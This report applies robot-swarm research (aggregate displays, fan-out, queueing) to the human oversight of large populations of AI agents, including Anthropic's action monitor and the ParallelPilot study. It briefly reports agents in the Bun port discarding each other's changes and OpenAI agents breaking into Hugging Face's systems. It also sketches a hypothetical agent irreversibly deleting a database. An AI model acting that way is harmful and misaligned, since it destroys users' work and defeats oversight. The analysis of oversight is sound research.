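# Lessons from human-swarm interaction for overseeing large populations of AI software agents

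## What are human-swarm interaction and the oversight of many AI agents?

Human-swarm interaction is the study of how people perceive, predict and direct robot swarms, which are large groups of robots whose collective behaviour arises from simple rules and local interactions. The field exists because one person cannot attend to each of two hundred robots separately and needs another way to understand and direct the group. People who run AI software now face a problem that looks similar. They start dozens of language-model agents at once, or tens of thousands in at least one company, and cannot read everything the agents produce. Most research on directing large groups of machines predates these agents, and it is not yet known how much of it applies to them.

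### Robot swarms

*Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) defines a swarm as a group of distributed machines that can organise themselves and generate group-level behaviour from decentralised local interactions. "Local" means that each robot senses and signals only nearby robots, and none has information about the whole swarm.

Flocking, the movement of birds or fish as one body, is the usual example. Robots can flock by following one rule over and over: read the headings of the neighbours within range, average them with your own, and turn to the average. Suppose four robots stand in a row, each in range only of the robots directly beside it, with headings of 0, 20, 40 and 100 degrees. After one round of averaging the headings are 10, 20, 53 and 70 degrees. After two they are 15, 28, 48 and 62. Further rounds bring all four to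 38 degrees, a heading that no robot started with and that nobody sent as a command. The name for this process, in which the members of a group reach a shared value by repeated exchange with their neighbours alone, is consensus. It depends on an unbroken chain of neighbours: if the fourth robot is out of range from the start, the other three settle on 20 degrees and the fourth carries on at 100. (Full flocking algorithms also include rules about distance, so that robots close up when they are far apart and back off when they are too near.)

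The group heading in this example is an emergent property, meaning that it comes from the robots' interactions and is not in any single robot's program. Emergence makes swarms attractive because a flock ideally survives the loss of a few members, but it also makes them hard to direct. Kolling, Sycara and colleagues (2013) point out in *Human-Swarm Interaction* that an engineer who knows what the group should do usually cannot infer directly what each robot should do.

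Unlike in a swarm, each robot in an individually tasked team has its own orders and plan. One robot might search the north corridor while another brings it a battery. Kolling's primer *Human-Swarm Interaction* lists explicit goals, individual and group plans, advanced capabilities and changeable roles as the distinguishing features of such teams. Hussein and colleagues similarly distinguish teams, whose members have different roles and expertise, from swarms, whose members are alike.

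The distinction matters to the operator because it changes how effort grows with the number of robots. Kolling's primer separates three cases. Commanding a swarm as a whole takes about the same effort whether the command reaches 50 robots or 500, which computer scientists write as O(1). Robots that work independently but need individual attention take effort in proportion to their number, or O(n). If the operator also has to manage how the robots depend on each other, effort grows faster than the number of robots. A system can move from one case to another mid-mission. For example, an operator who splits a swarm into *k* groups and commands each separately has *k* things to manage, much as if each group were a single robot.

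### How a person influences a swarm

The most direct method is a broadcast command, which tells all the robots, or a selected group, to switch to another behaviour, for example to stop, spread out or gather at a point. Another method is to steer a leader. If the operator makes the first robot in the row of four ignore its neighbour and hold 0 degrees, the averaging rule turns the other three to 0 as well. Kolling and colleagues describe earlier work in which operators steered either leaders or "predators" that the flock avoided. Leaders were better at moving a coherent flock, while predators could split it.

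An operator can also change a parameter, such as the distance at which robots attract or repel each other, to alter the range of patterns the flock can form. Or the operator can change the environment by placing a virtual beacon on the map, without needing to know where the robots are. Until someone removes it, the beacon gives a certain behaviour to every robot that comes within its range.

The choice of method affects performance even when the robots have the same behaviours available. In a 2013 experiment, Kolling and colleagues asked 32 people to direct swarms of 50 to 200 robots, either by selecting a group and giving it a command or by placing beacons. The swarms had to collect information from targets that appeared at random places and relay it through their own communication network. Selection generally worked better than beacons and scaled better to larger swarms.

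In open terrain, a simple autonomous swarm with no operator outscored the human-directed ones. Obstacles and complicated maps badly degraded the autonomous swarm's performance, while the people adapted and lost much less. The case for a human operator in this study therefore rests on adaptation to conditions that the algorithm's designers had not allowed for, rather than on better routine performance. Kolling's primer describes the operator's role in a way that fits this result: operators notice and make up for the autonomy's shortcomings, supply information that the robots cannot get, pass on changes in the mission's goals, and debug.

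All of this requires situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Anticipating is the difficult part with a swarm, because the operator may see every robot's position on the screen and still not know what pattern the robots will settle into after a command.

### Language-model agents and how people arrange them

In this report, "agent" means a language model that uses software tools to work on a task over many steps, except where it refers to a robot. The model receives a written task and writes an action, such as a command to run or a change to a file. A surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or someone stops it. Definitions of an agent differ in how much independence they require, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index*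 (2026), a catalogue of such systems, combines elements of existing definitions instead of choosing one.

Most people encounter the oversight of many agents as separate parallel sessions. A developer opens a few windows, gives the agent in each a different job, and moves between them. The agents have no information about one another, and the developer is the only link between them. Such interactive sessions are common. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed about 400,000 of them, from about 235,000 people, in its coding tool Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes what running several at once feels like. The agents spend much of their time idle, though press accounts of the same Anthropic research disagree about how much. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech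 jobs?* puts waiting for human input at around 80% of session time, whereas Quiroz-Gutierrez makes the weaker claim that it accounts for 80% of session *delays*.

In a second arrangement, an orchestrator stands between the person and the worker agents. The orchestrator is itself an agent, which assigns work to the others and collects their results. A well-documented case close to this pattern is the port of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to the language Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (jarred, 2026), published in July by Bun's creator, describes the port, which took 11 days in May. It used about 50 workflows, most of them run at different times. Each workflow was a loop that handed out pieces of work. One agent translated a file, two others looked for faults in the translation, and another applied the corrections. Claude wrote or revised the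 loops on request, so the dispatcher was partly an ordinary program rather than entirely an agent. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each, about 64 in all, and together they wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute.

One engineer oversaw this, reading outputs by hand and having Claude change the loop whenever something went wrong. Nobody could read everything at more than twenty lines a second, and jarred does not claim to have done so. Confidence in the result came from a test suite with over a million checks, the reviewing agents, and a policy of fixing the process that produced bad code instead of the code itself. Anthropic owns Bun and employs the account's author, so the account is not disinterested, but it is unusually frank about the false starts. Two minutes into the first full run, agents sharing one copy of the code began to issue commands that set aside or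 discarded uncommitted changes, including each other's. Forbidding those commands fixed the problem, but the work ran too slowly, so jarred split it among four workflows, each with its own copy of the code.

Agents can also share a channel, such as a message board, chat or document that they all read and write. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) summarises a talk by Clement Pang about Intent, an open-source system for running many agents. Intent's agents can search and edit a shared specification while they work. From experience rather than measurement, Pang reports that agents organise themselves around such a space once it exists, and also use it for logs, research and designs. Agents exchanged messages on a far larger scale in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

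Most of these arrangements are not really swarms, though developers often call any of them an "agent swarm". Pang recommends organising agents like a company, with specialists and a graph of tasks in which some block others, and Bun's workflows gave each agent a fixed role. Both are teams by the criteria of Hussein and colleagues. Neither has an equivalent of the averaging rule, a simple local procedure that every member follows and from which the group's behaviour can be derived. The Bun port came closest to swarm dynamics in the accident with the shared code, where agents disturbed one another through a common environment without communicating directly. Still, Kolling's primer conjectures that large-scale systems look like swarms, whatever their parts are. If so, groups of agents might resemble swarms more as the number of agents grows.

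### Agents running and agents supervised

The largest published figure comes from Anthropic. Soni reported in September 2026, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor screens every action before it takes effect. It handled more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 actions. A separate system reviews the record afterwards. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

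People at Anthropic see more than those 50, because employees also look at the work of agents they started themselves. But Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents, those that an employee directs, worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical staff half the working week. Employees have responded by building tools to make the agents' work visible and by monitoring pipelines of agents. Business Today reports that this kind of work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

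The same caution applies to smaller ratios. *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026), a December article about the Kiro team at Amazon Web Services, gives such a ratio in its headline. A ratio like that counts the agents someone is responsible for. It is harder to measure how many of them that person could follow well enough to catch a mistake. Such numbers are also not typical. In a Deloitte survey of 501 executives, which the Russian business outlet Инк reported, only about 15% described large-scale, coordinated use of several agents, and 42% were still testing a small number.

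### What the robot research offers

Four findings from research on robots are relevant to these situations. When a swarm is too large to watch robot by robot, an aggregate display can help a person follow it by showing properties of the group, such as its position, spread and direction. One person can supervise only a limited number of robots at an acceptable standard. This number is called the span of control, and researchers estimate it with a quantity called fan-out. Some swarms perform better if the operator waits before giving a new command, because the robots need time to settle after the last one. This effect is called neglect benevolence. Outlier detection, which looks for members that behave very differently from the rest, can reveal a faulty robot.

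AI agents differ from swarm robots in ways that could affect any of these findings. They often do different tasks, so two healthy agents may have little in common. They share no physical space, so a display can't place them on a map. They communicate in open-ended language, whereas a flocking robot sends little more than a position and a heading. Agents that run on the same model can also fail together. In the Bun port, the agents that wrote the code and the agents that checked it for faults were all Claude.

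## Can one display show what a whole population of agents is doing?

One display can often show what a whole robot swarm is doing. In several experiments, people who saw only a swarm's centre and outline, or only how many robots were in each state, did as well as people who saw every robot, and better on some measures. But those displays depend on the robots sharing a physical space and behaving alike, and software agents often do neither. A dashboard can still help a supervisor follow the agents' progress, but it is much less clear whether it helps anyone notice that an agent is doing the wrong thing.

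### Reducing a swarm to a few numbers

Most aggregate displays start with position. The centre of the swarm is usually the mean of the robots' coordinates. A display can show the swarm's spread as an ellipse, drawn from the variance of those coordinates, or as a convex hull, the outline a rubber band would form if stretched around all the robots. Showing the positions of *n* robots takes 2*n* numbers, as *Steering a Particle Swarm Using Global Inputs and Swarm Statistics* (2017) points out, while the mean takes two and the variance three, however many robots there are.

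Heading needs more care, because the average can be a direction in which no robot is travelling. In the flocking example where the fourth robot is out of range, three robots settle on 20 degrees and the fourth carries on at 100, so their average heading is 40 degrees. One remedy is to show how well the headings agree. If each heading is an arrow of length 1, the average of the arrows has length 1 when all the robots point the same way and shrinks towards 0 as the arrows cancel out. Here it is about 0.83. Another remedy is to show connectivity, which is whether an unbroken chain of neighbours links all the robots. Here the display would show two separate groups, which explains the odd average.

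When a swarm has to choose between options, the useful number is the share of members committed to each. This summary seems the most likely to be useful to a supervisor of software agents, because it doesn't depend on where the members are.

### Group displays against individual displays

*Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of display on a choice of this sort. Each participant supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones, and each group had to find the best new base within 500 metres of its current one, twice in a row. The drones chose much as honeybees choose a nest. Scouts inspected a site, returned to base and recruited others. A group committed to a site when 30% of its drones favoured it, and moved there when 50% did. The participant could add support for a site ten drones at a time, make a group drop a site, or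 force a decision once support had reached 30%.

One display showed every drone as a dot, coloured by its state. The other showed a single icon for each group rather than individual drones. The icon had four quadrants, one per state, and a quadrant grew brighter as more drones entered that state. Each site also had an icon, with one colour for its value and another for the support it had.

While they worked, participants answered questions that tested their situation awareness, such as which groups were investigating a certain site, or whether support for it would fall. Those with the group display answered 89.9% correctly, compared with 65.3% for those who saw every drone. The gap was widest on questions about what was happening then (91.7% against 58.6%), but still large on questions about what would happen next (89.9% against 65.5%).

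Better awareness did not clearly lead to better choices. The sites chosen with the group display had an average value of 92.1, against 90.3 with the individual display, and the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the gap in awareness may also come from something other than the display, because the two displays were tested on different people, 28 at Vanderbilt University and 28 at Oregon State University, with different software and screens. Users of the group display also relied on pop-up windows with exact figures for support. They kept more of these windows open than users of the individual display did, and Roundtree and colleagues took this as a sign that the icons needed improvement.

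Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) also varied the drones' decision algorithm in a wider analysis, *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, and found that no single combination of algorithm and display was best.

In a cleaner comparison, every participant used every display. Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States*, asked people to predict where a swarm would end up. Walker (2017) gives the details in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*. Twenty-six people watched 256 simulated robots gather at a point, flock or disperse. During each 30-second trial, they drew on a touch screen the outline they expected the swarm to have at the end. The score was the area shared by the drawn and actual outlines, divided by the total area the two covered together. This is a harsh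 measure, since two shapes of equal area that overlap by two thirds score only 50%.

Besides the full view, there were three reduced views. The first had a cross at the centre, an ellipse around the whole swarm and a smaller ellipse around its middle half. An off-centre inner ellipse showed which side of the swarm was denser. The other two views showed only a few "leader" robots, which the swarm selected by two different methods.

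| Display | Numbers sent per update | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 robots, with headings | 768 | 50.5% |
| Centre and two ellipses | 34 | 51.2% |
| Leaders on the outer boundary | 16 at most | 45.5% |
| Leaders spread through the swarm | varies | 46.9% |

Participants were as accurate with the centre and ellipses as with the full view, using less than a twentieth of the data, and were less accurate with the leader displays. A study of 26 people could have missed a difference, but any loss of accuracy from the summary was evidently small. Participants strongly preferred the full view even though it had not made them more accurate, which is a reason to be careful with preference ratings for any dashboard.

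Showing an operator less information can even help. *Steering a Particle Swarm* (2017) reports an online game in which players steered a swarm while seeing either every particle, the hull (the swarm's outline), the mean position, or the mean with an ellipse. Players who saw only the mean finished fastest, although the game's designers had expected performance to fall as they removed information. In an earlier report on the same four displays, *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), the mean with an ellipse came first. In both reports, the full view came third and the hull last. The hull did badly because one robot stuck behind an obstacle stretches the outline until it shows almost nothing about the others. However, the 2017 analysis dropped every game longer than 300 seconds on the assumption that the player had given up, and some of those players may just have been struggling.

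The good summaries all described where most of the robots were. The leader displays and the hull also compressed the swarm but did worse than showing everything, so aggregation alone does not guarantee a good display.

### Why position does so much of the work

A swarm's tasks are usually spatial, such as searching an area, surrounding a building or avoiding a wall. *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025) describes a tablet interface for a target-finding swarm and sorts the information the operator needs into six kinds: the locations of the robots and the target, the robots' motion, progress over time, obstacles, lost robots and trapped robots. Nearly all of this can be shown on a map. A robot's position can even determine what it does, as it did with the beacons that Kolling and colleagues tested.

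The second reason is that the members resemble one another. If a flock has a radius of ten metres, someone who knows only its centre can guess any robot's position to within ten metres. Headings can be guessed in a similar way once the flock has settled. A display that omits the individual robots therefore loses very little information, because the supervisor could infer most of what is missing.

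Human vision also helps. *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016) tested how well people recognise a swarm's behaviour when some robots move at random. In Walker's fuller account, 72 people watched videos of 2,048 robots online. On average they could still name the behaviour when 85% of the robots were moving at random, which left only about 300 gathering, flocking or dispersing. Several participants said they let their eyes go out of focus and waited for a pattern. But when all the robots moved at random, people answered correctly less often than for any real behaviour, so they must often have seen a pattern that wasn't there. People also misjudge simple properties of a group by eye. *Human perception and prediction of robot swarm motion* reports that the direction a swarm seems to be heading biases people's estimates of where its centre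 is. Drawing a cross at the true centre removes that error.

Even with robots, the map does not serve everyone. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an interface for a military swarm used by commanders, operators and engineers. Commanders and operators think in terms of the environment, so the map takes up much of the screen. The engineers who look after the robots' health have to find a particular robot quickly and work out what is wrong with it, so they need to see each robot's task status, logs, component condition and the path it took.

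A person who supervises software agents has much in common with those engineers. The supervisor has no terrain to look at, and when there is a problem, it is usually in one agent's work.

### Substitutes for a map

Some compression is still unavoidable. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents wrote 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, whereas an adult reads about five. A single agent writing without a break therefore produces text at least six times as fast as a person can read it. There are four obvious ways to compress the work of many agents.

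The simplest display is a **status count**, which shows how many agents are running, waiting for an answer, or finished. It derives directly from the share of drones committed to a site. That share had a precise meaning in the drone experiment because all 200 drones were choosing between the same sites and each counted equally. "Running" and "finished" can describe any task, so they give little information about a particular one. An agent solving the wrong problem still counts as running, and "finished" often means only that the agent reported that it had finished. The count also treats a ten-minute task the same as one on which the whole project depends.

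A **task-dependency graph** draws each task as a point, with an arrow to every task that has to wait for it. It is the nearest thing agents have to a swarm's connectivity, and it can answer a question that a count can't, namely what will stall if this agent stalls. The planning page in ParallelPilot, a research tool for developers, draws such a graph. In one example, adding page numbers to a list of support tickets and exporting that list both require changes to the same file, so the tool recommends doing them one after the other. But the graph contains only the dependencies that someone, or some model, thought of. A hundred tasks form 4,950 pairs, any of which might interfere. When agents in the Bun port began to discard each other's uncommitted changes, the link between them was a shared copy of the code, which no list of tasks would have included. (A graph of the messages that agents exchange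 would capture a different kind of connection again.)

A **similarity map** is a more ambitious attempt to replace the missing space. A model converts each agent's transcript into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and software then reduces the lists to two dimensions and plots them. The plot looks like a swarm, with clusters and stragglers, and can be a good way to discover what kinds of work are going on. The resemblance is misleading, because the axes have no fixed meaning and the reduction to two dimensions distorts some distances, whereas a robot map has the same scale everywhere. More seriously, agents with similar transcripts can cause very different consequences. An agent that deletes a test database and an agent that deletes the live one write nearly identical transcripts. So although knowing the centre of a robot flock limits how wrong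 a supervisor can be about any member, knowing the centre of a cluster of agents does not.

The last candidate is the **summary of summaries**. One model condenses each transcript to a paragraph, another condenses every twenty paragraphs into one, and a third condenses those. With 400 agents, the supervisor reads one page. Language suits this material better than dots do because it can describe unlike tasks, but rare details can get lost at each level. If each level has a 90% chance of keeping an important sentence, the chance that it reaches the supervisor after three levels is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The real figure could well be lower for the details that matter most, because a summary of twenty transcripts tends to describe what they share and can easily omit something that happened in only one.

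Summarising also doesn't correct errors in the original record, so even an accurate summary can be wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people use a web-browsing agent to order a pizza. One participant added garlic puffs and fries. According to the agent's log, the cart held three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

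These weaknesses are inferred from how each display works, not from experiments on people supervising hundreds of agents. Combinations may do better than any of the four displays alone.

### A population that is 90% complete

Suppose a company uses 100 agents to move its customer records from an old database to a new one, with one task per agent. Ninety agents have finished, and the progress bar shows 90%. Nine of the other ten are tidying up reports and help pages. The tenth will delete the old database once a check of the new copy passes. The agent running that check has finished, but it compared only the number of records, not their contents. Some of the new records are corrupt, and the old database holds the only good version.

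The bar is accurate but nearly useless as a guide to how much could still go wrong. If a mistake in any ordinary task would take an hour to fix and a mistaken deletion would take 10,000 hours, the company started with 99 + 10,000 = 10,099 hours at stake. Finishing 90 ordinary tasks removed 90 of those hours. The other 10,009, or 99% of the total, are in the last tenth of the work. This rarely happens with a swarm. If 90 of 100 robots have reached the goal, the missing ten are much like the ones that arrived, and losing them would reduce the swarm by about a tenth.

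None of the four substitutes deals with the problem properly. A status count shows the deletion only as one of ten running tasks. A similarity map probably places it next to agents that deleted temporary files. A summary of summaries might accurately describe the migration as nearly done, with some clean-up left. The dependency graph does best because it shows that the deletion comes after the check, but it also marks the check as complete.

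Here the supervisor needs to see the remaining irreversible actions individually rather than as an average, in a list that gives the evidence each one relies on and stays on the screen however full the progress bar gets. Somebody has to mark those actions in advance, but agents sometimes take drastic steps that nobody planned. This is a reason to supplement any display with automatic alerts and checks on single actions, like those that Anthropic's monitor makes.

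### What a dashboard did for 16 developers

ParallelPilot is useful evidence because Long and colleagues tested it in a controlled study. They began in June 2026 by interviewing 14 people in their own research organisation who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three sessions at a time. All 14 said keeping track took real effort. Ten had arranged their screens to see every session at a glance, and they watched for small signs such as a spinner that stopped. They stepped in when an agent finished, asked a question, hit an error or took far longer than expected. Questions and errors needed the quickest response and were also the events they missed most often. One person described coming back to a session and finding it stuck.

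The researchers drew five practices from the interviews: planning the work, isolating agents from each other, logging, observing, and triage (deciding which agent needs attention first). The tool supports all of them. A planning page proposes which tasks can run in parallel. A logger keeps a raw record, a medium-length account and a brief summary of each session, so the developer can start with the summary and move to the longer versions. The dashboard shows each task as a card in a column for done, running or next. When an agent needs an answer, its card turns yellow and blinks, and one click opens that agent's window.

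In August, 16 developers tried ParallelPilot, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each worked on two small software projects, one with ParallelPilot and one with only GitHub's Copilot. Each project had six tickets (separate pieces of work) to complete in 20 minutes. The researchers varied which set-up came first and which project it was used for.

| Measure (average) | Copilot alone | With ParallelPilot |
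|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing that an agent had finished or needed input (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Awareness of overall progress (1–7) | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Awareness of what each agent was working on (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting an agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

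The 63% gain in speed is large, and 14 of the 16 participants preferred the tool, but the ratings further down the table are more relevant to oversight. Awareness of the whole rose by more than two and a half points. Awareness of each agent rose by about one point, which just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The changes in control and in redirecting agents were small and not significant. With 16 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in either, but it found none as large as the improvement in awareness.

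The interviews afterwards suggest why. Some participants said that switching between windows and piecing together what each agent had done was tedious but had kept the work fresh in their minds. With the dashboard, they noticed sooner when an agent needed them, but they did less of this piecing together and knew less about what the agent had been doing. One described this as "giving up my internal representation", and another reported paying less attention to what each agent was doing and more to overall progress.

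The test has limits that matter when applying its results to large populations. Participants did not have to review or merge the code. The researchers checked that finished tickets corresponded to real changes but did not measure how well participants verified the work, so the 63% gain in output does not measure how many mistakes they caught. When asked which set-up made results easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose Copilot alone.

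It is also hard to say how much of the gain came from the dashboard, because participants got the whole tool and a five-minute video about it and its method. An exploratory analysis linked better task coordination to actual productivity, and better monitoring to *feeling* efficient. Long and colleagues call these links preliminary, but if they hold up, much of the gain came from the planning page.

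ParallelPilot is barely an aggregate display. It shows a card for each task, so it is closer to the drone display that showed every drone than to the one with four icons. People used it with about three agents, and a hundred cards would bring back the original problem.

### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, published in February 2026, measured whether people found errors, which ParallelPilot did not. It studied one agent's record of its work rather than a population, but a supervisor using any population display will eventually need to consult such a record.

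Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three 12-person studies using an agent that browses the web and lists its steps as it works. In the first, participants working with the agent often reached wrong answers. For example, ten of the twelve attempts to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes were wrong. Participants found the list of steps long, repetitive and hard to resume reading after looking away.

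The second study tested three shorter presentations of a finished task. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and they liked it least. A version organised around the task's requirements did best. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's approach was reasonable, and the neat flowchart seems to have encouraged that reasoning.

For the third study, the researchers built a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. They measured its effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People found errors faster (*g* = −0.65 for time), but their accuracy barely changed (*g* = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right (*g* = 0.85). With only twelve participants, the sizes of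 these effects are uncertain, but the combination is worrying because a supervisor who is confident in a wrong judgment will probably move on to the next agent instead of looking again, as an unsure one might.

The drone experiment showed a milder version of this. The group display raised the share of correct answers by almost 25 percentage points but left the quality of the chosen sites about the same. In ParallelPilot, awareness rose but control did not. The three studies measured different things, so they don't establish a general rule, but they do make it unsafe to judge a display by how well informed its users feel, or even by how well informed they are about status. A better test would be to plant known errors in the agents' work, including in tasks the agents have reported as finished, and count how many the supervisor catches with each display.

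## How many agents can one person supervise?

A display can show a supervisor which agent needs help, but a person can help only one agent at a time. Estimates of how many machines one person can handle run from two or three coding agents to more than 100 robots. Robot researchers have a simple formula that explains much of this range. It works best when the machines are alike, so it fits software agents less well, because their tasks often have little in common.

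### Fan-out

The formula needs two quantities. Neglect tolerance (NT) is how long a robot can go unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is the attention it then needs to bring its performance back up. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, combine them into the share of a person's time that one robot takes:

share = IT / (IT + NT)

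A robot that works alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention takes 3 minutes out of every 15, or a fifth of the person's time. Five such robots take all of it. Fan-out (FO) is this number of robots, or one divided by the share:

FO = (IT + NT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain the same formula another way in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. While one robot works alone for 12 minutes, the person has time to give four others 3 minutes each. The "+ 1" counts the first robot. Crandall and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound that applies only to robots that are alike and do not depend on each other.

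A supervisor who demands better performance has to return to each robot sooner, so neglect tolerance and fan-out both fall. A claim that one person can supervise 20 agents therefore means little unless the reader knows how good the agents' work has to be.

In their 2004 paper *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. The robots came in three types with identical controls. One type stopped at the first obstacle, another bounced off obstacles and carried on, and the third planned a route around any obstacle within range of its sensors. In each of two competitions, eight people raced for prize money. Each had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and Olsen and Wood measured the average number that were active.

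| Type of robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a route | 5.11 | 9.09 |

All three types had the same controls, so the formula should have implied the same interaction time for each. The implied values were roughly equal, between 2.7 and 3.4, and the differences were not statistically significant. The gain from 1.46 robots to 9.09 came almost entirely from simpler mazes and from robots that coped better alone.

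When the maze did not fit on the screen and people had to scroll, the implied interaction time rose by 25% to 46%, and fan-out for the planning robots fell from 5.11 to 3.97. The formula was also less reliable for people who could barely keep one robot moving, because the nature of the interaction changed: they spent their time entering commands rather than planning.

### Why the practical limit is lower

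At first, Olsen and Wood measured neglect tolerance without a supervisor, by putting a robot in a random place, giving it a random goal and timing how long it made progress. The resulting predictions of fan-out were much too high. Videotapes showed that people redirected robots early when they saw a dead end ahead, and gave them nearby goals because they didn't trust the robots to reach distant ones. The competitions therefore used the time a robot was active between commands. The same mistake would be easy to make with software agents. A benchmark might show that an agent can work alone for two hours, but a supervisor who doesn't trust it will check on it after 20 minutes.

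Another omission is waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, studied one operator in charge of several uncrewed aircraft. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, a student presentation on that work, list the reasons why an aircraft waits. The operator may be working out and entering a solution, may be busy with another aircraft, or may not yet have responded to the new situation. Interaction time already includes the work on a solution. Adding the other delays as waiting time (WT) gives a corrected formula:

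FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each robot in the earlier example also loses 3 minutes while it waits and the operator regains context, fan-out drops from 5 to 12/6 + 1 = 3. In a simulation of identical, independent aircraft, Cummings and Mitchell found that waiting cut predicted capacity by up to 67%. The main source of delay was loss of situation awareness.

Agents sometimes have to wait even if the supervisor notices everything, because their requests for help can overlap. Suppose five agents each work alone for an average of 12 minutes, then need an average of 3 minutes of help, with both times varying at random. In the standard queueing model, which assumes exponentially distributed times, an agent waits almost four minutes on average for the supervisor. Only about 3.2 of the five agents are working at a typical moment, compared with four under the simple formula, yet the supervisor is idle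 a fifth of the time. With three agents, the average wait falls to about 1.4 minutes.

So a supervisor needs some spare capacity. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo similarly concluded from simulations in which several operators shared a group of robots that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

Interaction time can also grow with the number of agents. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling that robot's goals and problems, solving the problem, and entering the command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots to look through, and recalling takes longer when their situations differ. If every service takes 3 minutes plus half a minute for each other agent the person is tracking, the limit with no waiting falls from five agents to three. Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013), in *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, built a model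 of the operator to explain why, in earlier studies, each added vehicle contributed less and further vehicles eventually reduced what the whole group achieved.

### One commander and more than 100 robots

The best-known evidence for a much higher limit comes from the OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme, run by DARPA, a US military research agency. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) used the programme's field exercises at US Army urban training sites to study whether a swarm of different kinds of robot would overload its commander, as earlier research suggested it might. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that in that research, more ground robots had meant a higher workload and often worse overall performance.

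Adams's group estimates workload using wearable sensors. According to Oregon State University, where Adams works, the method estimates total workload and seven components of it, such as cognitive, visual and fine motor effort, with a separately trained model for each component. The group applied it to OFFSET's results for one person supervising over 100 ground and aerial robots. Adams says in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that the commanders' estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time. The commanders completed their missions, often in difficult temperatures and winds.

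This is consistent with the fan-out formula only if the robots handled nearly all of their own movement. A commander who divided attention equally among 100 robots could give each one 36 seconds an hour, which is too little to steer them individually. If a robot needed five seconds of attention per visit, it would have to work alone for more than eight minutes between visits to allow a fan-out of 100. Adams also points out that aerial robots meet fewer barriers than ground robots, which have to deal with kerbs. In the maze experiment, too, fan-out was higher when there were fewer obstacles.

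A commander can also escape the formula by giving one order to a whole group of robots, as swarm operators do with broadcast commands.

However, completing a mission is a weaker test than catching every mistake, and matters less for oversight, because a swarm can succeed while several of its robots fail. The short periods of overload are also more worrying with software agents. A drone that gets no attention for three minutes may be able to hover, but an agent with access to a live database can do lasting damage in that time.

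### One command to start, many results to check

In *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, Sycara (2016) applies the fan-out formula to independent robots, which require human effort in proportion to their number, and argues that control of very large groups has to move towards single commands. But giving commands is often the smaller part of the job. In Predator drone operations, 77% of the human effort went into using the information that came back, which Sycara identifies as the bottleneck.

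Language models have made the imbalance easier to see. In *UAV-SwarmAgent*, Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues (2026) simulated a system in which the operator types one sentence, such as a request to check some houses for fire. A language model picks places to inspect, ordinary software divides them among up to five drones, and a smaller model on each drone looks for the incident. The drones found the incident in 244 of 255 missions. The operator's sentence is the same length for five drones as for one, so commanding more drones takes no more effort.

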